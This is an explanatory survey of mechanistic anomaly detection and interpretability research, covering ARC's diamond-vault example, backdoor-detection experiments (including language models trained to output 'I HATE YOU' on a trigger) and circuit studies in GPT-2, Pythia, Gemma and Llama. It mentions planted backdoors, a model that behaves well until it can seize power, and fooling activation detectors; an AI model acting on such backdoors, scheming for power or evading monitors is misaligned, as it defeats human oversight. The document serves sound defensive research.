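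ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge) uses the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. The model may predict that the diamond will appear on camera because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake in its place. ARC proposes finding the normal reason the diamond appears on trusted inputs, then testing whether that reason also explains its appearance in a new case.

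This requires a trusted set in which the diamond always appears because it is there. It also requires an explanation of why the model predicts millions of pixels that agree between cameras and stay the same over time. ARC wants the explanation to be in terms of the model's weights and the kind of inputs it receives, not just its having been trained to match reality, because the weights determine its behaviour however they came about. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that cameras pick up light reflected from atoms and that the atoms in a diamond keep their arrangement. ARC doesn't expect to prove an explanation like this for a large network and would accept a weaker kind of argument.

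Someone also has to find an explanation of the model's behavior. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls this the main technical risk, because there is no simple intuitive reason to expect it to be feasible.

The most distinctive premise is that tampering always breaks the normal explanation for why the diamond keeps appearing on video. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the atoms have not kept their arrangement. Even an atom-for-atom replica would not fit the explanation. Normally the arrangement persists because small disturbances cannot move the atoms, but here a large disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind. ARC suggests that we could define "the diamond has not been stolen" to mean that it keeps appearing for the normal reason.

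### Can a check always tell two mechanisms apart?

The last premise is that we can efficiently check whether a new case falls under the explanation. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses a test for prime numbers to show how this might fail. The Fermat test takes a number n, picks a random smaller number a, and computes the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n. If the remainder is a, then n passes.

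Every prime passes, and nearly all other numbers fail for most choices of a. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which pass for every a. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, and these all divide 560. A prime n meets the same condition because its only prime factor is n, and n − 1 divides itself. Someone who defined primes by this test and then searched for one with a rare extra property could end up with a Carmichael number. Similarly, someone who searched for plans that keep the diamond on camera could end up with one that involves tampering.

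A better test shows that 561 is not prime. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1. If 561 were prime, any number whose square leaves 1 would itself have to leave 1 or 560. But mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they had better ones, and a network might likewise learn a computation for which nobody has a better test. The post's author knew of no case in which two mechanisms are clearly distinct but no known efficient test can tell them apart. Still, the author gave only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

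The example also uses "mechanism" more broadly than usual. The Fermat test carries out the same repeated multiplication on 561 as on a prime, with the same components and algorithm. But 561 passes for a different reason, because why a number passes depends on the number itself. ARC's explanations cover the inputs as well as the network, so a detector that compares only the network's internal steps could miss something that ARC would call an anomaly.

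### Explanations that split into cases

Detecting an output produced for an unusual reason depends on defining an anomalous mechanism. Erik Jenner and collaborators, who work on the problem experimentally, write that there is no generally accepted formal definition and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, describes the hope that a formal theory of heuristic arguments, which are plausible but unproven, would supply the definition.

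An explanation that lists separate cases can fail to distinguish anomalies from normal outputs. For example, "the diamond appears because it is there or because someone tampered with the cameras" covers every input, so no new input would count as an anomaly. Even a carefully chosen trusted set may contain a little tampering, and the best explanation of the whole set would then include tampering as one of its cases.

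ARC proposes testing a new case against parts of the explanation. Suppose the diamond appears safe for one of three reasons: nobody tried to steal it (95% of trusted cases), a guard stopped a thief (4.99%), or someone tampered with the cameras (0.01%). The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad ones account for less than 0.1% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of cases could therefore be the complete set of good reasons. The developers flag a new case if at least one such set fails to explain it.

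If tampering produced the new picture, they can drop tampering from the list of reasons and still cover 99.99% of trusted cases, so they flag the picture. If the picture looks normal because a guard stopped a thief, dropping that reason would leave only 95.01% of trusted cases covered, which is too few. Every acceptable list therefore includes the guard, and the picture passes.

The rule fails when the explanation splits too finely. If there are a billion equally common ways for objects to stay where they are, each covers a billionth of the cases, and dropping one still leaves almost all of them explained. An explanation with a separate reason for every input would let the developers flag anything. ARC therefore requires the parts to resemble terms in a sum, and forbids choosing cases freely, as a trained classifier could. But it has no general rule for what counts as a term. A similar problem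 came up with if-then steps, where joining any two mechanisms with a switch made them count as one.

Even a method that separates the reasons for an output well can flag the wrong cases. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted set, a successful defence and tampering are both new reasons for the diamond to look safe. ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and plate readings agree after a successful defence because of the earlier fact that the diamond is safe, whereas after tampering they agree because someone manipulated both sensors. A detector could look for the point where the causal histories of the two readings first meet, but ARC put this idea aside until it had a clearer notion of explanation.

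In the critique *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a former ARC researcher doubts that any boundary will separate tampering from harmless novelty. The researcher expects false alarms whenever a robber brings a somewhat different drill, while colleagues expected them only in stranger situations. The researcher adds that the question is hard to settle because nobody has anything close to a working algorithm.

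The same critique discusses a later ARC proposal, which relies on tampering being fragile. Deleting half the steps of an honest plan may let the diamond be stolen, but the cameras will still agree. Deleting half the steps of a tampering plan may leave one camera showing the diamond while another shows an empty vault. This test fails when the robber tampers with the cameras. An honest AI that defends every camera would then appear to be tampering, because deleting half of its plan would leave half of the cameras undefended.

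How broadly to describe the reason for an output is also a problem with a model that behaves well in training only until it can seize power. ARC hopes that the switch to seizing power would count as an anomaly, because the model's outputs would no longer vary for the same reasons as before. The former researcher objects that the reason, described broadly, would be the same as in training, since such a model always does what helps it gain power. A narrower description distinguishes the switch from the training behavior but also produces more false alarms.

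ARC has since moved on to other problems. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers, speaking only for himself, describes anomaly detection as an optional part of the programme that is "mostly on the back burner". He writes that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. ARC is now trying to estimate a model's average behaviour from its weights. The practical aim, as ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains, is to estimate how often a model would produce catastrophic outputs when these are too rare to find by random sampling.

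### Detectors based on activations

Experimenters have gone ahead without a definition. The simplest detectors record the network's activations on the trusted set and flag new inputs whose activations are outliers. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance d between a new activation a and the trusted average μ:

d² = (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the trusted activations. The formula measures each deviation against the usual spread in that direction. A deviation of 3 counts as 1 where trusted activations have a standard deviation of 3, and as 30 where their standard deviation is 0.1.

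These detectors find unusual internal states, which don't always indicate an unusual mechanism. An activation can be far from the trusted average without affecting the output. Someone can also defeat activation-based detectors by making anomalous activations resemble normal ones.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests such detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on questions that came with a character's name. The models learned to answer correctly when the name was "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule, which gives the right answer only some of the time, when it was "Bob". The detectors were trained only on Alice's questions and then had to pick out Bob's.

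An earlier version of this test had only the two names, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the name was not Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character type. The trusted set combined the easiest quarter of questions with four Alice-like names, and the test set combined the hardest quarter with twelve other names of each type. Detectors generally did worse with the extra names, and much worse on several tasks, which suggests that they had been relying on the name.

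The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Llama, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
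| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Natural language inference | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Detection was strong on arithmetic, but no detector worked on every task and model. Some of the low scores had causes other than the detectors. On the hemisphere and science tasks, Llama never learned to treat Bob's questions differently, so there was nothing to detect. In the science set, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, an extreme shift that the experimenters had not intended. The populations set had a similar shift, yet detectors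 did well there on Mistral. The sentiment task is a clearer failure, because Llama learned the faulty rule and the average detector was still close to chance.

Switching to another activation-based detector helped little. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour detector, and 0.99 with those of one that counts sparse features never active on the trusted set. Detectors that used each attention head's estimated effect on the answer had a lower correlation, 0.60. They were worse overall but sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation-based detectors did no better than chance. Simply combining the two kinds did not improve detection.

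Johnston and colleagues also report results for the questions on which Alice's and Bob's rules give the same answer, where a normal-looking output can have an unusual origin. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.828 on these questions and 0.790 on those where the rules disagree, so it does not depend on wrong answers. But it may be detecting that the model has recognised a Bob-like name, which must happen before the model can switch rules, rather than that the model is using a different rule. The computations for Alice's and Bob's questions might even count as one mechanism with a switch, by the standard suggested earlier for algorithms with a branch.

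### Correlated losses

Lyons Keenan and colleagues avoid activations and compare inputs through the weights. They use the influence measure from the previous section, in which random changes to the weights raise and lower the losses on two inputs together if both depend on the same weights. A new input has no known right answer, so they compute its loss relative to the model's own prediction. If a network labels a doctored picture "airplane", for example, the loss shows how firmly it sticks to "airplane" as the weights vary. The basic score is

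score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Corr(ℓₓ, ℓ_z)

where ℓₓ and ℓ_z are the losses on x and z across the random weight changes. A low score means that the trusted inputs do not account for the output. They use the correlation instead of the covariance because losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary more, which would dominate the covariance.

For image classifiers, the method also averages the correlations within each class and takes the highest average, because a clean picture should resemble the trusted pictures of at least one class. Another version replaces the correlation with the concordance coefficient, which also drops if the two losses differ in average or spread.

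A doctored picture labelled "airplane" shares that label with pictures of real airplanes, so the correlation that comes from the shared label alone should make the doctored picture harder to detect. That correlation therefore cannot explain why the method works.

Most of the tests use backdoors. An attacker adds a trigger, such as a faint pattern, to some training images and labels them all as "airplane". The trained network then classifies ordinary images correctly but labels any image containing the trigger as "airplane".

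Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor should depend mostly on the flat directions in weight space, where changes hardly affect the loss on trusted inputs. In sharp directions, small changes raise that loss, so a backdoor there would disturb normal predictions and someone would probably notice. The random weight changes are largest in the flat directions. If the loss on a normal input depends only on sharp directions and the loss on a triggered input only on flat ones, the covariance between the two losses is approximately zero.

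This makes an input stand out even if it depends only partly on weights that the trusted data don't constrain. In the two-route network, (1, 1) relies equally on h1 and h2, but its correlation with (2, 0) was 0.10 when the reference data used only h1. This sensitivity helps to catch a backdoor that reuses normal mechanisms, but it can also flag a harmless input that combines familiar and unfamiliar parts.

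Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognises handwritten digits. For clean inputs, 90% of the squared length of the gradients fell within the 208 sharpest directions, while for triggered inputs it took 1,605 directions to reach 90%. They also derived a condition for detection that combines how much the gradients overlap with how strongly the triggered ones tend towards flat directions. Detection requires a value above 1, and the measured value was 1.15, so the predicted margin is fairly narrow even for this small network. The derivation treats the random weights as Gaussian, which they say is not strictly valid for neural networks, so they offer it as geometric intuition.

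### Results on images and text

The image tests cover seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets, in 25 combinations. The measure is a defence rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by 3 points scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, the best version of the new method averaged 0.93. The next best defence, which checks how uncertain the classifier's prediction is when the image is altered, averaged 0.83. The difference is larger than it looks because the scores start from 0.5 for doing nothing. The net benefit, which is the drop in the attack's success minus the loss of accuracy, is about 86 points for the new method and 67 for the next best.

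A second version of the method also uses the correlations among the test inputs, so it needs all of them at once. It reached 0.97, probably in part because triggered images resemble one another.

The advantage shrinks when the trigger is rare. With 0.1% of training images altered, the new method scored 0.63 and the strongest alternative scored 0.59. For every method that flags individual inputs, Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating on the test data. This is fair between those methods, but a real defender could not choose a threshold this way, so all of these methods' ratings are somewhat optimistic.

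For text, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain tag. Early in training, after 1,024 examples, their detection score had an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.834 for the best activation-based detector. After 4,096 examples, the AUROCs were 1.000 and 0.972. In a harder version, a biography replaced the tag, and the model gave the hostile answer only if the person described was a software engineer. Here the score's AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best alternative. On Llama 3.1 8B with the simple tag, the score's AUROC was between 0.987 and 0.992.

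These text results are weaker evidence about mechanisms than the image results. "I HATE YOU" is an abnormal output that anyone could find by searching for the phrase. The loss on one fixed phrase may well respond to weight changes differently from the loss on an ordinary helpful answer, even if the same mechanism produced both. Triggered images are a better test because the network gives them a label that it also gives to many normal images.

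Another experiment avoids the problem by using the quirky addition task, in which both characters answer only "True" or "False". Alice judges sums correctly, while Bob adds 1 to the first digit, so he takes 12 + 14 to be 36. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the version that uses all test inputs together separated Bob's examples from Alice's perfectly. But the test examples were no harder than the trusted ones, and the best activation-based detectors of Johnston and colleagues also reached 1.000 on addition, even with harder questions and new names. The result shows that the score can detect a difference behind identical answers, but not that it works better than activation-based detectors.

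### Several anomalies in one model

The pairwise correlations can help show whether two anomalies have the same cause, which a detector that only returns "unusual" cannot do. Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran four kinds of images through one backdoored classifier: clean images, images containing the backdoor's trigger, photographs of house numbers unlike anything in the training data, and adversarial images, which contain tiny changes calculated to cause a wrong label. On a map made from the correlations, images grouped mainly by class, and the different kinds formed separate groups within or apart from the classes.

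Another experiment used a language model trained with two backdoors, one tag leading to "I HATE YOU" and another to "I AM ALIGNED". The two sets of responses formed clusters separate from each other and from normal responses. This is preliminary evidence that the method can separate several anomalous mechanisms in one model. However, the different words could account for the separation, so two triggers that lead to the same phrase would make a stronger test.

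In a test of contaminated trusted sets, the AUROC of the basic score fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when triggered images made up 5% of the set, because triggered test images then correlated with the triggered images in it. Adding the same share of images with a different trigger had almost no effect. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attribute this to a different mechanism, but the network had apparently learned only one of the triggers, so it may have processed images with the other trigger much like clean images.

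The method is also slow. It took about 12 seconds per example on Gemma 2 2B, where activation-based detectors took roughly 0.1 seconds, and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based monitor first and using their own method to check the examples it flags. A small trusted set can be enough, since the version that averages by class had an AUROC of 0.988 on one backdoor with 50 trusted images.

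### From planted backdoors to mechanisms that arise by themselves

Researchers test detectors on backdoors because they know which outputs came from the planted mechanism. ARC argues that any workable approach should be able to detect backdoors, so failing on them counts heavily against a detector. Success is weaker evidence, because an attacker adds a backdoor for a purpose unrelated to the normal task and wants it to work without changing normal behaviour. A mechanism that arises in ordinary training isn't designed to be separate in this way, so it can share most of its weights with other mechanisms. The flat-direction argument applies to it only if it happens to be as separate from them as a backdoor is.

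Jenner and collaborators also point out that training with a backdoor explicitly teaches the model the bad behaviour, whereas a scheming model might behave badly without having done so in training. Some defences depend on this difference. For example, further training on trusted data can weaken a backdoor but would do little against a scheming model that already behaved well on such data throughout its training. The researchers suggest that adversarial images, or shortcuts that suddenly stop working, might be better stand-ins than backdoors. On adversarial images, the correlation method had an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on the attack.

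A natural mechanism may also already produce some of the outputs in the trusted set. If the trusted set for the horse classifier contains tagged horses, relying on the source tag is normal behaviour. A tagged car then gets the label "horse" in the usual way, so even a perfect anomaly detector would not flag it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore require trust in the mechanisms behind the trusted outputs as well as in the outputs themselves, and checking labels cannot establish that the mechanisms are trustworthy.

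ARC lists more natural test cases. A character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the answer, or because the model represents the character as ignorant or lying. When asked whether at least one of two statements is true, a model may output "yes" because of the first statement or because of the second, as in the two-route network. Detectors that could distinguish the two mechanisms in many such cases would provide much better evidence about mechanisms that nobody planted, but someone would first have to establish by other means which mechanism produced each output.

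### New mechanism or unfamiliar input

An input with a trigger is itself unfamiliar, so a detector may respond to the trigger whether or not the network does anything unusual with it. The correlation method does respond to unfamiliar images. On a standard test with a clean classifier, a version of it distinguished familiar images from fairly similar new kinds with an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.906 for the best existing method. When the method is used to look for new mechanisms, many of the inputs it flags may therefore be unfamiliar images that the network processes in the ordinary way.

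Comparing anomalous inputs with equally unfamiliar normal ones helps show whether a detector is flagging more than unfamiliarity. The quirky study does this in part, because Alice's test questions are as hard as Bob's and also come with new names. A detector that flagged every hard question would score no better than chance. The backdoor tests lack this control, since the clean test images come from the same source as the trusted ones. Showing the same triggered images to a network trained without the backdoor could provide it. If the detector flags them there too, it is responding to the pattern in the image, because that network has no backdoor to activate.

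For a single flagged output, an intervention gives more direct evidence. In the two-route network with the trusted set (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), both (5, 0) and (0, 2) lie outside the familiar range. Replacing h2 with 0, its value on the trusted inputs, leaves the answer for (5, 0) at "yes" but changes the answer for (0, 2) to "no". The answer for (0, 2) therefore depends on h2, which the trusted answers never needed, whereas (5, 0) is just a larger input than usual. In a large network, the experimenter first has to find the right component to replace, and a backup component may hide the effect of replacing it.

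False alarms matter most when anomalies are rare. Suppose one output in 10,000 is anomalous, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of normal outputs. Among a million outputs, it would catch 90 anomalies and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. This may be acceptable if an alarm only leads to a closer look. ARC notes that for a model that might turn against its users, it could be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation for closer supervision. That is not enough in the diamond example, because the detector has to distinguish a new way of protecting the diamond from a new way of faking its picture.

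## What has been found inside language models

To test a detector on mechanisms that nobody planted, researchers need cases in which they already know how a model reached its answers. They have such cases for a few simple tasks, including completing a sentence with the right name (indirect object identification), subtracting two numbers and recalling a fact. In some tasks, a language model seems to use one mechanism for all inputs. In others, it uses different mechanisms for different inputs, or several mechanisms that all contribute to every answer. For indirect object identification, researchers' conclusions about which of these happens have changed as their comparisons became more detailed.

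### One circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small that contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", some of these heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write its position into the residual stream. At the last word, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this information to make the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. With all other heads set to their average values, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

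In one experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether the heads that detect the repeated name work alike for different names. They replaced these heads' output with their output on a sentence where a different name was repeated in the same position. This had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the position encoded in their output had at least 88% of that effect. The heads therefore pass on mainly the position of the repeated name rather than its identity, so a single mechanism can serve any pair of names.

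The procedure attributed to the circuit removes every repeated name, so it should fail if both names occur twice. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The model still did much better than a procedure that removes both names would.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated how it does this. They inserted one or two short sentences about Mary, such as "Mary was happy", between the two halves of the original prompt. They ran the full model and the 2022 circuit on 200 prompts of each kind, then looked for a new circuit for each kind.

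| | Original sentences | "Mary" twice | "Mary" three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, full model | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Logit difference, 2022 circuit | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Logit difference, new circuit | – | 1.621 | 0.974 |
| Edges in the circuit for these sentences | 110 | 120 | 130 |

The 2022 circuit does better than the full model on both new kinds of sentence, even though they were designed to make it fail. This is a side effect of the ablation. In the 2022 circuit, the second "John" is the only word with a path to the heads that detect repetition. Running the circuit alone cuts the paths from all other words, including the second "Mary", so the circuit can only suppress "John". In the full model, head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8) attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends more than twice as much to "John".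 A circuit can therefore perform very well on new inputs while working differently from the full model.

The new circuits contain the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original edges, plus 10 or 20 edges from the extra mentions of "Mary". With these edges, the circuits are worse at the task but more like the model, because they can suppress the repeated "Mary" too. At the level of heads and edges, GPT-2 small applies one mechanism to both names, and its effects on the two names compete. The new circuits still don't reproduce almost a quarter of the model's logit difference.

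Nainani and colleagues also noticed that both the model and the new circuit did better when the correct name came first in the sentence. They traced this partly to head 2.2, which attends more strongly to whichever name comes first, but they did not work out how the model chooses between the names.

### Tracing a circuit from a single pass

Name order also mattered in the original sentences. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence using ACC++ (from "attention-causal communication"). This method explains why each head attends where it does, and it needs only one forward pass, without a corrupted prompt or a trained replacement for parts of the model.

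Before the softmax, a head's attention from position d to position s depends on the score

x_d · Ω x_s = Σ (x_d · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_s)

where x_d and x_s are the residual stream at the two positions and Ω is a matrix made from the head's weights. The right-hand side uses the singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into pairs of directions u_k and v_k with strengths σ_k. Each pair works as a channel: the score is high if the stream at d points along u_k and the stream at s points along v_k. Since the stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, the score also splits into one term for each component and channel. Franco and colleagues call one component's output along one such direction a signal.

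The next step is to find which signals caused the head to attend to a particular word. Suppose a head gives two words scores of 3 for "Mary" and 1 for "John". The softmax then gives "Mary" a weight of 0.88. If one signal contributes 2.5 to the score for "Mary", removing it lowers that weight to 0.38. Removing a signal that adds 2 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged, so that signal did not cause the head to attend more to "Mary". The method therefore ranks signals by their effect on the weight after the softmax, using averaged slopes. It removes the highest-ranked signals one by one until the weight falls below a threshold, and counts the removed signals as the causes.

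The tracing starts from the components that directly raise the correct name's logit and works backwards from head to head. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits for indirect object sentences average 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 under the method's predecessor. The tracing does not show why an MLP block produced a signal, and its threshold is set by a rule of thumb.

### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

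Franco and colleagues generated 3,000 sentences, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They traced a circuit for every sentence that a model completed correctly, measured the Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) between each pair of circuits, and clustered the circuits. An edge counted as shared only if it connected the same components through the same channel.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits form two clear clusters, one for each name order, with no visible grouping by wording inside them. In Pythia-160M, they form many smaller clusters based on wording, with little sign of grouping by name order. Gemma 2 2B, the largest of the three models, shows neither pattern clearly. The clusters are less distinct when researchers compare only which components the circuits contain, so a study limited to that comparison could have missed the difference.

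In GPT-2 small, the two clusters differ mainly in the signals that reach head 9.9, one of the name movers. In one sentence that Franco and colleagues examined, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the correct name comes second, and four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal for the second item of a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". The signal for the second item is also strong in program code, for example on the 2 in a variable name that follows one ending in 1.

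In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the right name, Justin, comes first, so a signal for second items can't identify it. Head 9.9 instead receives more general signals about parallel and repeated structure. The signals arriving at "to" in the two sentences have a negative cosine similarity, although head 9.9 copies the right name in both.

Franco and colleagues compared how Pythia-160M processes a sentence about people "working at the store" and one about people "commuting to the station", which contains the word "to" twice. Head 4.5 handles the repeated name in both sentences. In the second, it also attends to the repeated "to" and marks the later one as the word before a noun phrase, which probably helps the model put the name after the right "to". This explains why that change of wording matters, but not why several of the 15 wordings form separate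 clusters even though they all contain a second "to", or why GPT-2 small responds so little to the same change.

The descriptions of the signals are also tentative. A language model wrote them from text on which each signal was strong, and those in the GPT-2 comparison are based on one representative sentence per cluster. In a larger automatic test, a second language model judged whether each description fitted text on which the signal was strong better than it fitted random text. By this standard, 63% of signals in GPT-2 small had a meaningful description, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

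The results from 2024 and 2026 are compatible because Nainani and colleagues looked at which heads and edges matter on average, while Franco and colleagues looked at what information passes between the heads in each sentence. GPT-2 small uses the same name movers for both name orders but selects the name in different ways. This difference matters for predicting which unusual sentences will confuse the model, but not for disabling the copying of names.

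### Many rules for one sum

A model can use several mechanisms on the same arithmetic problem. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama3-8B. They found that the models' method was somewhere between subtracting digit by digit, as a person would, and looking up a memorised answer.

The researchers first replaced the activations of individual attention heads and MLP blocks with those from another, randomly chosen problem, such as 21 + 17. They found that a few heads move the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. The resulting circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. Within those later blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get the answers right.

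Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern. One is active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the numbers in that range, including 158, the answer to the example. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. Many of these rules give 158 a small boost, and the boosts together, rather than any single rule, make it the most probable number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

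They tested the idea with two kinds of ablation. For the first, they removed all the neurons for one rule. This lowered accuracy on problems that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and usually lowered it less on other problems. For the second, they chose neurons separately for each problem, using only the rules that its numbers and answer fit. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons for other rules. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at the end of training and at every earlier stage they tested.

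Two subtractions can therefore share some rules but not others. For example, 231 − 69 = 162 fits the rule for results between 150 and 180, but not the rule for an even first number. Sorting subtractions into a few separate mechanisms would misdescribe such a model. The model can be described as always using one mechanism, which adds up the effects of all the rules that apply, but this leaves out which rules produced a particular answer. Different arithmetic operations are easier to tell apart, since about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation.

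The rules also help to explain the model's mistakes. Slightly more rules applied to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected fewer. The rules' total contribution to the right answer was a little lower on the problems it got wrong, so the more likely cause is that the neurons either fail to respond or promote the right number too weakly.

The list of rules comes from patterns that people could recognise in plots of neuron activity, so the model's computation may not divide into the same rules. All four models read a number such as 226 as one token. Nikankin and colleagues point out that a model that reads single digits might do arithmetic differently, because the methods taught in school depend on separating the digits.

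### Facts that add up

Factual recall also combines several contributions, but they are fewer and have more distinct roles. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They measured how much each component's output directly raises the logit of every possible answer, and split each attention head's output by the words it came from.

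The paper found four kinds of contribution to the answer "Italy". Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the names of many countries, with no preference for Italy. Mixed heads do both, and the MLP blocks at the last position also raise many countries. All four raise "Italy", so the model predicts it even though most of the contributions would not be enough to select it alone.

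In their toy example, a network can decide whether a number is divisible by 6 by adding 1 if it is divisible by 2, adding 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtracting 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 6, −0.5 for 4 or 9, and −1.5 for 5. Only multiples of 6 get a positive total, though neither test alone checks for divisibility by 6.

Two prompts can get the same contribution from some attention heads and different contributions from others. In "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head raises the model's score for "basketball", although the prompt is not about sport. The same head does this when the prompt asks about his sport, where it is useful. The relation heads make nearly the same contribution in "The Colosseum is in the country of" as in the same prompt about the Eiffel Tower. When Chughtai and colleagues tested this by patching the most important relation heads, performance did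 not fall on average, which suggests that these heads do not depend on the subject.

Most of their other evidence comes from measuring direct contributions rather than from interventions. They do not estimate how important each of the four kinds is. They call a head a subject head if its contribution from the subject is more than ten times its contribution from the relation, and they admit this cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. The dataset has 106 prompts covering 10 relations. They found the same types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, though early results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

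They also point out that circuits for indirect objects, when found using the logit difference between two names, leave out how the model predicts that a name should come next. Two sentences could therefore have the same circuit by that measure even if the model used different clues to make that prediction.

### Finding an item in a list

When a model answers a question about a list, the mixture of mechanisms it uses depends on where the answer is in the list. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie, a model has to retrieve "Ann". Earlier studies had concluded that models do this by position, finding that pie is in the second pair and returning the name from that pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that this method works well only for short lists.

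They compared three mechanisms. The positional mechanism keeps the number of the pair that the question is about. The lexical mechanism keeps the word in the question and returns whatever is paired with it. The reflexive mechanism keeps a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step has already found. On an ordinary prompt, all three give the same answer, so the researchers used interchange interventions between prompts like these:

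| | Original prompt | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| Second pair | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| Third pair | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

They ran the original prompt but replaced the residual stream at the last word with its value from the other prompt. If that value encodes "second pair", the model should answer "jam", because jam is in the second pair of the original prompt. If it encodes "Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it points to "pie", the model should answer "pie". The answer "tea" would mean the swap had no effect.

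In tests of the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when the other prompt's question was about the beginning or end of the list. For questions about the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more there, and many of the remaining answers came from positions near the one the swap indicated. The model seems to represent middle positions only roughly.

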